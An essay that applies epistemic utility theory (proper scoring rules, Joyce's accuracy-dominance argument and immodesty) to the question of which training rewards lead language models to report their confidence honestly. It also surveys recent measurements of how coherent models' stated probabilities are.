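# Epistemic Utility Theory as a Foundation for Training Language Models to Be Honest

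## What is the question, and what background does it need?

Epistemic utility theory is a branch of formal epistemology that treats beliefs roughly as decision theory treats actions. Decision theory assigns each action a value that depends on how the world turns out, and uses these values to determine which action a rational person would choose. Epistemic utility theory assigns a similar value to states of belief, usually their accuracy, and derives rules of rational belief from it. Many of the functions that measure accuracy in this theory also serve as loss functions in machine learning, where engineers train a model by adjusting it until the loss is low. Large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots, are trained this way too. The question is whether the philosophers' arguments for these functions give anyone a reason to train a language model with one objective rather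 than another.

A language model that is 60% sure of the answer to a factual question can state the answer without qualification, state it and add that it is 60% confident, or say "I don't know". Which of these it learns to do depends on how its developers score it, and the scoring schemes in use or proposed reward different responses.

The standard reward for training models to reason is binary: 1 if the answer matches the reference answer and 0 if it does not. Under it the flat answer earns 0.6 on average, the words "60% confident" add nothing, and "I don't know" earns 0. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract from the binary reward the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome. A stated 60% then earns 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36 on average, and a claim of certainty only 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20. Another old remedy, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues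 (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, recommend in a new form, is to take points off for errors. If a wrong answer costs 3 points, answering at 60% has an expected score of 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, and the model does better to abstain. (If it costs 1 point, answering pays again.)

| Scoring scheme | Flat answer | Answer with "60%" | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
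| Binary reward | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Binary reward minus squared error of the confidence | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Right 1, wrong −3, abstention 0 | −0.60 | −0.60 | 0 |

In the middle row, an unhedged answer counts as an answer with 100% confidence, and "I don't know" counts as a wrong answer with 0% confidence.

No such calculation exists for human raters. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that a learned model of people's preferences rates highly. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists RLHF among the sources of overconfidence because it rewards confident responses whether or not they are correct. If that is right, the flat answer also earns more reward under RLHF. How much more must depend on who the raters are and whether they check the answers.

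Each scheme makes some behaviour optimal, but none gives a reason to want that behaviour. Epistemic utility theory gives reasons for using a certain class of scores, based on accuracy alone. The question is which training objectives, if any, those reasons support, and whether they support honesty or only something close to it. The case also assumes that it is meaningful to call a language model "60% sure". Many people would dispute that, and the dispute matters later, but the definitions do not depend on how it is resolved.

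### Credences and scoring rules

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011), someone who says "I'm 70% sure I switched off the gas" expresses a credence of 0.7. A report is the answer or confidence that a speaker or model states, and it may differ from the underlying credence.

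A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a credence or stated confidence based on whether the claim is true. Lower scores are better, and reversing the sign turns the penalty into a reward. If $q$ is the stated confidence in a claim, the Brier score is the squared difference between $q$ and the truth value, which is $(1-q)^2$ if the claim is true and $q^2$ if it is false. The log score is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, which is $-\log q$ if the claim is true and $-\log(1-q)$ if it is false. A false claim made at 60% confidence gets a Brier penalty of 0.36 and a log penalty of about 0.92 (using natural logarithms). At 100% confidence, the Brier penalty rises to 1 and the log penalty becomes infinite.

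It is easy to write a reasonable-looking rule that pays people to lie. In *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, Neyman (2024) imagines a weather forecaster whose payment equals the probability she gave to the weather that occurred. She believes there is a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain. Her expected payment is 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54 if she reports these beliefs, but 0.70 if she reports a 100% chance of sun.

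A scoring rule is strictly proper when this cannot happen: by the lights of any probability $p$, the expected penalty is lowest at the report $q = p$ and nowhere else. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. With probability $p$ the claim is true and the penalty is $(1-q)^2$; with probability $1-p$ it is false and the penalty is $q^2$. The expected penalty is therefore

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 \;=\; q^2 - 2pq + p \;=\; (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

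The term $p(1-p)$ does not contain $q$, so no choice of report can reduce it. It is the expected penalty due to uncertainty, and for the model in the opening case it is 0.24. The term $(q-p)^2$ is the additional expected penalty for misreporting. It is zero at $q = p$ and 0.16 for a model that is 60% sure but claims certainty. The log score is also strictly proper. Its expected penalty, $-p\log q - (1-p)\log(1-q)$, is convex in $q$ and has its lowest point at $q = p$.

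The definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contains a slip. The entry treats scores as utilities, so higher is better, and requires that $p\,s(1,x) + (1-p)\,s(0,p)$ have its unique maximum at $x = p$. The second term should contain $s(0,x)$ instead of $s(0,p)$. As written, that term does not vary with $x$, and even the Brier score would fail this condition, because the best $x$ would be 1 for any $p$ above 0.

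A strictly proper scoring rule gives an honest report a higher expected score than any other report. Neyman points out that under a looser definition, which requires only that honesty score no worse than the alternatives, even a rule that always gives a score of zero counts as proper. A binary reward treats stated confidence the same way, so an honest 60% gets the same reward as any other number. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (2026) similarly says that plain classification accuracy is not strictly proper, because it depends only on the predicted label and not on the probabilities behind it.

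The letter $p$ has two readings, which differ in what they imply about honesty. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, introduce propriety with a forecaster who believes $p$ and picks the report with the lowest expected penalty. A page later, $p$ is the distribution that the data come from and the report is a statistical model, so the same inequality means that the average penalty is lowest when the model matches the data. The first reading requires someone who has a belief and chooses what to say in view of it. A training algorithm doesn't require this, because it works by changing a model's parameters so that penalties on actual outcomes fall. Writers on machine learning move freely between the two readings. For instance, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) explain why proper losses suit a learning algorithm by quoting a remark that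 such losses encourage a forecaster "to be honest". Perhaps the step from matching the data to honest reporting can be justified, but strict propriety alone does not justify it.

### How developers train a language model

Training goes in stages, which differ in what they compare the output with.

During pretraining, a model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every token, which is a word or a piece of one) at each point in a very large body of text. The penalty is the log score of the word that came next. Averaged over the text, this is the cross-entropy loss, and minimising it is maximum likelihood estimation. The log score is strictly proper, but here it scores predictions of which word the writer used, not whether the writer was right. Pretraining therefore does not specifically train a model that is 60% sure of some fact to write "60%" or "I don't know". The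 model learns to give those words about as much probability as their frequency in similar contexts warrants.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good replies, often written by people. They usually apply the same word-by-word penalty to these replies. The model learns to answer as the demonstrator did, so if the demonstrator knew a fact and stated it without hedging, training pushes the model to do the same, however unsure it is.

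RLHF scores whole replies that the model writes. Raters compare several replies to the same prompt and mark which they prefer, a second model learns to predict these preferences, and its predictions become the reward. The reward therefore depends on how people judge the answer, and those people may or may not know the truth.

Reinforcement learning with a binary reward again trains the model against facts, though only some of them. A program compares the final answer with an answer key, or runs code against tests, and returns 1 or 0. This is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and it suits mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. Developers mix and repeat these later stages, which are together called post-training.

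### Accuracy, calibration, truthfulness and honesty

Discussions of "honest AI" tend to run these four together, and the objectives above bear on them differently.

Accuracy is closeness to the truth, measured by a scoring rule. If it rains, a forecaster with a credence of 0.9 in rain (Brier penalty 0.01) was more accurate than one with a credence of 0.6 (penalty 0.16), regardless of what either knew.

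Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the frequency of being right, so that claims made at 70% are true 70% of the time. It is a property of a series of reports, not of a single one, and it can be achieved without skill. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), which gave the Brier score its name, includes ten real forecasts of rain, and it rained on three of those occasions. A forecaster with no skill who said "30%" all ten times would have been perfectly calibrated, with a penalty of 0.42. The actual forecasts had a penalty of 0.19. (Brier added up the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so these figures are double what the formula above gives.) *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (Joyce, 1998) rejects calibration as a measure of accuracy altogether. A language model can likewise be well calibrated while knowing very little.

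Truthfulness is saying what is true. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the paper's first author and told it to answer only if it knew. Over three attempts it replied with 3 July, 15 June and 1 January; the right date is in autumn. If a fourth attempt had given the right day by luck, the reply would have been truthful, but nobody would want to call it honest if the model's credence in that day was about one in 365.

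Honesty is saying what one believes, whether or not it is true. A model that gives a popular misconception high credence and repeats it when asked is honest but untruthful. Conversely, Neyman's forecaster believes the chance of sun is 70% but reports 100%. If the sun comes out, her dishonest report gets a perfect Brier score. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, she should expect a worse score from exaggerating, but her score on a single forecast doesn't show whether she exaggerated.

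*AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast events, distinguishes two gaps that help show where honesty could fail. The information gap is the difference between the best forecast from everything on record at a given date and the best forecast from what the model actually looked up. The reporting gap is the difference between that second forecast and the one the model reports. Two different failures can produce a reporting gap. A model might misjudge the evidence it found and sincerely report the result, or it might judge the evidence well and report something else. Only the second failure is dishonest, and a score based only on reports and outcomes can't be used to tell which one occurred.

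### From weather forecasts to loss functions

The history begins with Brier at the US Weather Bureau, who worried that verification schemes led forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system", and proposed a score that would give them no reason to forecast anything but what they thought. Brier's argument was about observed frequencies. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, John McCarthy (better known for the programming language Lisp) first stated propriety clearly in the modern sense in 1956; I. J. Good had by then proposed the log score. Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage turned scoring rules into a way to find out what a person believes. In the game that Joyce reconstructs from their work, a miser receives a dollar, names a number for each of several propositions, and pays back part of the dollar once the truth is known. If the penalty is quadratic, her best policy is to name her actual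 degrees of belief. According to *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008), scores were in effect a reward system for human experts through the 1960s and 1970s. In 1998 Joyce dropped the payment and turned from reports to the beliefs themselves. On this view, a rational believer aims at accuracy for its own sake. Joyce argued that for any credences that break the laws of probability, some alternative that obeys them is more accurate however the world turns out.

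Joyce saw that this change of subject shifts the burden of proof. De Finetti and Savage could choose any rule they liked, because someone who cares only about money will minimise any penalty paid in money. Anyone making an argument about rational belief must first show that the rule measures inaccuracy, or nobody has a reason to care about the penalties. A developer who trains a language model is in the same position as de Finetti and Savage, because training optimises for whatever reward the developer specifies, even a bad one. The fact that a model learns to maximise a reward is therefore no evidence that the reward was a good one. To show that it was, the developer needs an argument like Joyce's.

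Machine learning adopted proper scoring rules mostly without epistemic utility theory's arguments for them. Cross-entropy and squared error became standard losses for models that output probabilities, but researchers have only recently begun to use proper scoring rules to reward the confidence that a language model states in words. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained forecasting models on five such rules. Under all five, a truthful probability is the best report in expectation, but the resulting models differed in calibration and in the mix of bias and noise in their errors.

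## What do the accuracy arguments prove?

Like nearly every argument in epistemic utility theory, Joyce's combines a condition on how to measure the value of beliefs with a rule of rational choice from decision theory, and uses a theorem to derive a rule for belief from the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example that uses plain beliefs instead of credences. Suppose a true belief is worth $R$, a false one is worth $-W$, and suspending judgment is worth 0, where $W > R$ because error is worse than truth is good. Someone who believes two propositions that cannot both be true ends up with $R - W$ if one of them is true and $-2W$ if neither is. Both values are below zero, so she would have done better to suspend judgment on both, whatever the facts. In decision theory, it is irrational to choose an option that is worse than some alternative however the world turns out, so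 it is irrational to believe both propositions. Critics can dispute the condition on value or the rule of choice, but the conclusion follows from them by arithmetic.

### The dominance theorem

For credences, the usual condition is that the measure of inaccuracy is continuous (small changes in credence never make the penalty jump) and strictly proper. The next section covers why a measure should be strictly proper. Credences are probabilistic, or coherent, if they obey the laws of probability. Under these laws, a logical truth gets credence 1, a contradiction gets 0, and if two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of the credences in each. One set of credences strongly dominates another if its penalty is lower in every possible world. It weakly dominates if its penalty is never higher and is lower in at least one world.

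For any continuous and strictly proper measure, and any finite list of propositions, the dominance theorem has two clauses:

1. If someone's credences in these propositions are incoherent, some coherent credences in the same propositions strongly dominate them.
2. If her credences are coherent, no other credences in the same propositions even weakly dominate them.

De Finetti proved this for the Brier score, and Savage later studied the link between proper scores and convex functions, which the general proof relies on. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) proved the theorem in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* for every continuous, strictly proper measure that adds up penalties proposition by proposition. Pruss (2021) dropped the requirement that penalties be added up in this way in *Proper Scoring Rules and Domination*, and Richard Pettigrew and Michael Nielsen published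 versions of this stronger theorem in 2022.

The argument needs both clauses. Suppose someone can name any whole number and receive that many dollars. Whatever number she names, a larger one would have been better, but nobody would call her irrational for stopping somewhere. So the rule of choice excludes an option only when it is dominated by one that is not itself dominated. Clause 2 guarantees that coherent credences are not dominated. It follows that rational credences obey the laws of probability.

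Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in a proposition X and also 0.6 in not-X. If X is true, her Brier penalty is $(1-0.6)^2 + (0-0.6)^2 = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52$. If X is false, the two terms swap and the total is the same. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 have a penalty of 0.50 whether X is true or false.

| Credence in X | Credence in not-X | Penalty if X is true | Penalty if X is false |
|---|---|---|---|
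| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 1.62 |

Credences of 0.9 and 0.1 are also coherent, but they don't dominate 0.6 and 0.6, because they do far worse if X is false. The theorem guarantees only that at least one coherent alternative does better in every world.

### Why the gain is certain

The proof is easiest to see as a picture. Plot the credence in X on one axis and the credence in not-X on the other. The two possible worlds are the corners $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and the Brier penalty is the squared distance from the believer's credences to whichever corner is actual. The coherent credences form the line segment between the corners. (For any list of propositions, de Finetti showed, the coherent credences are exactly the weighted averages of the truth values in the possible worlds.)

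The point $f = (0.6, 0.6)$ lies off this segment, and the nearest point on it is $g = (0.5, 0.5)$. Moving from $f$ to $g$ is called projection. The line from $f$ to $g$ meets the segment at a right angle, so Pythagoras' theorem applies to the triangle formed by $f$, $g$ and either corner $w$:

$$\|f-w\|^2 = \|g-w\|^2 + \|f-g\|^2, \qquad 0.52 = 0.50 + 0.02.$$

The guaranteed gain of 0.02 is the squared distance moved, $0.1^2 + 0.1^2$. It is the same whether X is true or false, so getting it doesn't require knowing which.

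With other lists of propositions, the coherent region can be a solid shape. The angle at the nearest point is then right or obtuse, and the gain is at least the squared distance. Predd and colleagues describe a forecaster who assigns 0.95 to an event E and 0.55 to an event F, although E cannot happen without F. The nearest coherent forecast assigns 0.75 to both, at a squared distance of 0.08. Moving to that forecast lowers her penalty by 0.08 if both events occur or neither does, and by 0.48 if F occurs without E.

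Other strictly proper measures need a different notion of distance. Let $\varphi(x)$ be minus the expected penalty of someone who has credence $x$ and reports it. Strict propriety makes $\varphi$ a strictly convex function, and the distance from $x$ to $y$ is the gap at $y$ between its curve and the tangent drawn at $x$:

$$d(y,x) = \varphi(y) - \varphi(x) - \varphi'(x)(y-x).$$

Mathematicians call this a Bregman divergence. For the Brier score, it equals $(y-x)^2$. Its sum over the propositions satisfies the same inequality at the nearest coherent point, so the proof works as before. Under the log score, moving from credences of 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.5 and 0.5 lowers the total penalty by about 0.04 in either world.

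Clause 2 has a shorter proof. Suppose a rival set of credences weakly dominates a coherent set. Then the rival's penalty is no higher than the coherent set's in any world, so someone with the coherent credences cannot expect it to be higher. But strict propriety requires her to expect a higher penalty from every rival, so no rival can weakly dominate a coherent set.

### Immodesty

This last step uses what philosophers call immodesty. Credences are immodest if the person who holds them expects them to be more accurate than any alternative. For coherent credences, immodesty is strict propriety applied to beliefs instead of reports. Someone who is 60% sure of X expects a higher Brier penalty for a credence of 0.5 or 0.7 than for her own.

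Under a measure that is not strictly proper, a person can expect to become more accurate by changing her beliefs without new evidence. The payment that rewarded Neyman's weather forecaster for exaggerating is one such measure. If someone measured the accuracy of her own beliefs that way and cared about nothing else, she should make herself certain of whatever she thought most likely. Immodesty rules out believers who expect to gain accuracy this way.

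An immodest believer need not be arrogant, since she can think that other people know better. She may expect an expert to be more accurate than she is, as long as she doesn't know what the expert thinks. Once she finds out, she has new evidence. She also expects any inquiry that might change her credences to make them more accurate. Immodesty doesn't make anyone accurate, though. A conspiracy theorist with coherent credences expects them to be more accurate than any alternative, just as a careful scientist does.

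Strict propriety also supports conditionalization, the standard rule for learning. After someone learns E, the rule sets her new credence in a proposition to her old credence in the proposition and E together, divided by her old credence in E. Suppose she is 60% sure of X and is about to see the result of a test that is positive in 80% of cases where X is true and 30% of cases where it is false. Conditionalization sets her credence in X to 0.8 after a positive result and 0.3 after a negative one. Before the test, she expects this plan to have a Brier penalty of 0.18, compared with 0.24 if she ignores the result. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace proved that conditionalizing has the lowest expected penalty of any plan for responding to the evidence, when the expectation is calculated with the earlier credences. This is because her old credences, restricted to the worlds where the result is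 positive and rescaled, are themselves probabilities, and under strict propriety no other credences have a lower expected penalty when those probabilities are used to calculate it. Ray Briggs and Pettigrew later gave a dominance argument, which shows that for anyone who plans to update in another way, some other pair of starting credences and plan has a lower combined penalty in every world.

### Two objections

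Aaron Bronfman, in unpublished work, pointed out that different measures of accuracy may favor different replacements for a believer's incoherent credences. If several measures are legitimate, credences that dominate hers by one measure might risk a large loss of accuracy by another, and it could then be reasonable for her to keep her own. One reply is that a single measure is correct, and some philosophers have argued this for the Brier score. Another is to accept several measures and note that incoherent credences are dominated under all of them, even if by different replacements. That seems enough to call the credences irrational, but it leaves the believer without advice on what to replace them with.

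The objection is weaker for a developer, who has to choose one loss anyway. It also has no force between the two most common losses, Brier and log, in the simplest case of a claim and its negation. Suppose the credences are $x$ in the claim and $y$ in its negation. The Brier projection moves the credence in the claim to $m = (x + 1 - y)/2$, the average of $x$ and $1 - y$. If the claim is true, this changes the log penalty from $-\log x - \log(1-y)$ to $-2\log m$. The new penalty is lower because the product of two different positive numbers is less than the square of their average. The same reasoning applies if the claim is false. Such agreement is not guaranteed for every measure and every set of propositions.

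Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson raised a different worry, that a more accurate alternative may fit the evidence worse. Suppose someone knows that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and her credences are 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. These are incoherent, and their Brier projection is 0.55 in heads and 0.45 in tails, which reduces her inaccuracy by 0.045 however the coin lands. But her credence in heads would then no longer match the known chance. No credences that dominate hers keep heads at 0.7, because with heads fixed there, lowering her credence in tails makes her less accurate if the coin lands tails, and raising it makes her less accurate if the coin lands heads. Perhaps, then, the evidence gives her a reason to keep the credences she has.

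Pettigrew and Joyce have both defended the dominance argument. One possible defence is that her credences already failed to fit the evidence, because anyone who knows that the chance of heads is 0.7 can work out that the chance of tails is 0.3. Credences of 0.7 and 0.3 don't dominate hers, because they do worse if the coin lands tails, but their expected penalty by the known chances is 0.42, against 0.51 for hers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of the argument that compares credences by their expected penalty under each possible set of chances. This version favours credences that are coherent and match the known chances. Another defence limits the dominance argument to initial credences, which a believer holds before she has any evidence. She then updates on evidence by conditionalization, which always keeps coherent credences coherent.

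I think these defences save the philosophical argument, but the coin still holds a warning for developers.

Projection spreads the correction over both numbers, even though the 0.7 was right. This is certain to reduce the total penalty, but here someone who looked at the evidence would have changed only the 0.6.

### What the theorem offers a trainer

Suppose a developer asks a model how likely a claim is to be true and, in a separate session, how likely it is to be false, and gets 60% both times. Replacing both answers with 50% lowers the total Brier penalty whether the claim is true or false. This guarantee holds even if the stated numbers don't express anything worth calling a belief. But it requires that the answers don't affect the facts and that the list of questions is fixed. With both answers at 50%, leaving the second question unanswered would cut the penalty from 0.50 to 0.25.

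This makes coherence attractive as a training signal, because correct answers are often expensive or unavailable. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes to measure incoherence with de Finetti's older betting argument. Treat each stated probability $p_i$ as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if event $E_i$ occurs, and let an adversary buy or sell tickets at those prices. The penalty is the largest profit that the adversary can guarantee per unit of total stake:

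$$L(p) = \max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1}\; \min_{\omega}\; \sum_i b_i\,\big(\mathbf{1}_{E_i}(\omega) - p_i\big).$$

Here $b_i$ is the stake on event $E_i$ (negative if the adversary sells), and $\omega$ ranges over the possible worlds. If the probabilities are 60% for a claim and 60% for its negation, the adversary sells half a ticket on each, collects 0.60 and pays out 0.50 in either world, for a profit of 0.10. The penalty is zero exactly when the probabilities are coherent, and linear programming can compute it quickly. It is also the smallest amount $d$ such that changing each probability by at most $d$ can make them all coherent. Betting and accuracy arguments appeal to different values, but they classify the same probability assignments as coherent.

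However, the theorem's guarantee does not extend to a coherence penalty. Projection moves the answers to the nearest coherent point, but the penalty is zero at every coherent point. Training could therefore turn 60% and 60% into 90% and 10%, which has a Brier penalty of 1.62 if the claim is false. Andrews says that coherent beliefs can still be terrible and that other training signals remain essential.

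Choosing between the coherent options therefore requires something besides coherence, which might come from outcomes. Andrews cites Chandak and colleagues (2025), who trained forecasting models on what happened and found that the models also became more consistent, although they weren't rewarded for consistency. It might also come from what a model learned in pretraining. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) analyses methods that improve a model without labels by making its behaviours jointly more likely, a looser sense of "coherence" than obeying the laws of probability. According to its main theorem, these methods succeed when the pretrained model already approximates the process that generated the data well. If that is the condition for success, consistency training draws out knowledge that a model already has, and it can't be expected to correct a misconception that the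 model holds consistently.

### How coherent are current models?

Several tests from 2026 measured whether the probabilities that models give obey the laws of probability. The results depend heavily on the model, the task and how the question is asked.

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) applied the betting measure to 15 models. For each of 100 combinations of a stock and a date, they showed a model the stock's last 60 daily returns. They divided the possible returns for the next day into four ranges and asked for the probability of each of the 14 events that can be defined from these ranges, such as the return falling in the lowest range or falling outside it. They asked every question in a fresh session. The average guaranteed profit ran from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, about twice the profit available against probabilities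 of 60% for an event and 60% for its negation. The models' Brier scores differed much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but ranking the models by Brier score gave largely the same order as ranking them by guaranteed profit, with a rank correlation of 0.91. This fits the theorem, but it can't show that incoherence caused the errors, since a weaker model may be both less coherent and less accurate.

Further experiments on GPT-OSS-120B suggest that much of its incoherence came from answering each question in isolation. When Andrews and Sarkar asked for all 14 probabilities in a single query, the incoherence almost disappeared. Averaging repeated answers helped only a little, because 95% of the answers were identical on all five attempts. Irrelevant remarks, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way," increased incoherence, in some cases by a factor of about ten. Andrews and Sarkar suggest rewarding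 models for their answers to a whole group of related questions. This seems a sensible use of the theorem, because coherence is a property of groups of answers and a reward for single answers can only encourage it indirectly.

Language models violate even the simplest law of probability, that the probabilities of a statement and its negation sum to 1. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested this law on 480 pairs of questions about 160 texts, each with three possible labels. It compared Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, with the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B. Jev's sums differed from 1 by 0.064 on average. Qwen's differed by 0.122 when it stated its probabilities in words, and by 0.293 when the researchers took them from the probabilities of its first output token. Under the token method, Qwen rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 of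 the 480 pairs. The two methods also erred in opposite directions, so some of the incoherence must come from how the researchers extracted the numbers rather than from a single set of beliefs behind them.

A model can also look coherent only because its confidence barely varies. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, gave a Qwen reasoning model questions that take two steps to answer. Confidence in the whole answer should never exceed confidence in the second step once the model has been told the answer to the first. When they measured confidence by how often 16 sampled answers agreed, the model broke this rule on 31% of questions. The model's self-reported confidence produced far fewer violations, but only because it was nearly always close to 100%, which leaves little room for violations. Li and colleagues describe a system that gives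 each of three labels a probability of 1/3, and each negated label 2/3, whatever the text says. This system satisfies all their checks but conveys nothing about the text. A developer who rewards coherence therefore needs to reward accuracy as well.

Exact coherence is not a useful pass mark either. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated probabilities with probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and required four inequalities to hold almost exactly. No combination of model and subject passed in more than 0.206% of cases, so the size of the violations is more informative than their number.

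Frontier models do better by that standard. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven of them on the law of total probability. In one kind of item, a model reads the track records of several news sources and their current reports about whether a factory will close. In separate calls, it gives the probability of closure, the probability that one of the sources is careful, and the probability of closure if that source is careful and if it is careless. The first number should equal the average of the last two, weighted by the probabilities that the source is careful or careless. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 missed by 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5 did worst, with an average gap equivalent to about nine points near 50%. For some models, the inconsistencies persisted when Potash reworded the questions, so asking those models again would not remove them.

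Potash knew the correct probability for every item and so could compare inconsistency with error. Within every model, larger inconsistencies went with larger errors (rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62). Some correlation is inevitable, because two estimates that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. Inconsistency is still a useful sign of error when the correct answers are unknown, but it is much less useful for deciding how to fix the error. One obvious way to restore coherence is to keep the model's other answers and replace the direct answer with their weighted average, but that average was closer to the truth than the direct answer in only 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model. When the two clearly disagreed, the direct answer was usually worse for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the average was usually worse for Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

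## Which measure of accuracy should a trainer use?

The dominance theorem covers only strictly proper measures, and the most obvious measure of inaccuracy is not one of them. This is the absolute difference between a credence and the truth value, which gives a credence of 0.7 a penalty of 0.3 if the claim is true and 0.7 if it is false. Someone with a credence of $p$ who reports $q$ expects a penalty of

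$$p(1-q) + (1-p)q \;=\; p + (1-2p)\,q.$$

The expected absolute error is a straight line as a function of $q$, so its lowest point is at one end. Someone with a credence of 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.42 if she reports 0.7 and 0.30 if she reports 1. Anyone with a credence below 0.5 does best to report 0. The same fact is familiar in statistics. The mean of a list of numbers minimises the average squared error, while the median minimises the average absolute error. The median of a list of ones and zeros is whichever is more common.

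With several propositions, the absolute difference can even reward incoherence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* considers three propositions of which exactly one is true. Credences of 1/3 in each are coherent, and their total penalty is 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3 whichever proposition is true. Credences of 0 in all three are incoherent, since one of the three must be true, but their total penalty is only 1, so they dominate the coherent credences. Under the Brier score the order reverses, with a penalty of 2/3 for the coherent credences and 1 for the incoherent ones. Joyce gives a similar case in *Accuracy and Coherence* (2009). Someone who knows that a die is fair has a credence of 5/6, for each face, that it will not come up. Her total absolute penalty is about 1.67 on any roll, and she could reduce it to 1 by becoming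 certain that no face will come up.

### Joyce's argument from immodesty

Joyce (2009) adapts an argument by Allan Gibbard to explain why every legitimate measure must be strictly proper. The argument starts from immodesty. Credences that lack it, which Joyce calls modest, give the person who holds them a reason not to rely on them. When a measure makes credences modest, the fault might lie with the credences rather than the measure, so Joyce looks for credences that are clearly rational. If someone knows that the objective chance of a claim is 0.7, and knows nothing else that bears on it, her credence should be 0.7 (a rule called the Principal Principle). Any coherent credences, the argument continues, could match the chances in some possible world, and someone there could learn that they do. So any coherent credences are the right ones to have in some situation, and no legitimate measure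 should make them modest.

This excludes more than the absolute difference. Suppose the penalty is the difference raised to some power $z$ greater than 1. Joyce shows that the report with the lowest expected penalty is then

$$q = \frac{p^{\,y}}{p^{\,y} + (1-p)^{\,y}}, \qquad y = \frac{1}{z-1}.$$

At $z = 2$, the Brier score, this gives $q = p$. Someone who knows that the chance is 0.7 does best to report about 0.84 at $z = 3/2$ and about 0.60 at $z = 3$. Only $z = 2$ makes every coherent credence immodest.

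Alan Hájek objected that not all coherent credences could be chances. A person can have credences about what the chances are, and it is unclear whether such claims have chances. The encyclopedia extends the objection to ethics and mathematics, which matters for language models because developers train them on a great deal of mathematics. *When Propriety Is Improper* (Blackwell and Drucker 2017) gives a clearer example, in which someone is certain that the chance of a claim is 1 but has a credence of 0 in the claim. The laws of probability allow this, but nobody could arrive at these credences by learning the chances and following the Principal Principle.

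Pettigrew has replied to Hájek on Joyce's behalf. One available reply uses Extensionality, a condition Joyce discusses in the same chapter, which says that the penalty depends only on the credences and the truth values, not on what the propositions are about. For any coherent credences in a finite list of ethical or mathematical claims, we can imagine a wheel of fortune with segments sized so that claims about where it stops have the same logical structure as the original claims and have those credences as their chances. A measure that makes the credences immodest for the wheel must then make them immodest for the original claims too. This reply also handles Blackwell and Drucker's case, but it will not persuade anyone who rejects Extensionality, for example on the grounds that some truths are more important than others.

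Blackwell and Drucker raise two further doubts about what immodesty can justify. A believer who expects other credences to be more accurate could change how she values accuracy instead of changing her credences. And if she expects an alternative to be exactly as accurate as her own credences, she has no reason to change anything, so the argument supports only propriety, not strict propriety. Neither doubt matters much for a developer. The developer chooses the measure for the model, and has a separate reason to require strict propriety, because a measure that allows ties gives the model no reason to prefer the honest number.

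### Closeness to the ideal credences

Other arguments start from the idea that the ideal credences are 1 in every truth and 0 in every falsehood, and that inaccuracy is distance from them. Their conclusions depend on how that distance is measured. Hannes Leitgeb and Pettigrew required inaccuracy to increase with Euclidean (straight-line) distance and, with some further conditions, derived the Brier score as the only legitimate measure. Pettigrew, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, now concedes that they gave no reason for choosing this distance. Replacing it with the sum of absolute differences, while keeping the other conditions, yields the absolute measure instead.

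Euclidean distance does not guarantee propriety by itself either. *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein 2017) considers someone with a credence of 0.9 in a claim and 0.1 in its negation. If her penalty is the plain Euclidean distance, she expects a penalty of about 0.25 for her own credences and only 0.14 for certainty in the claim. Squaring the distance removes this incentive to exaggerate. It preserves which of two sets of credences is closer to the truth in a given world and changes only how much more a large error counts than a small one. The idea of closeness alone does not determine how much more it should count.

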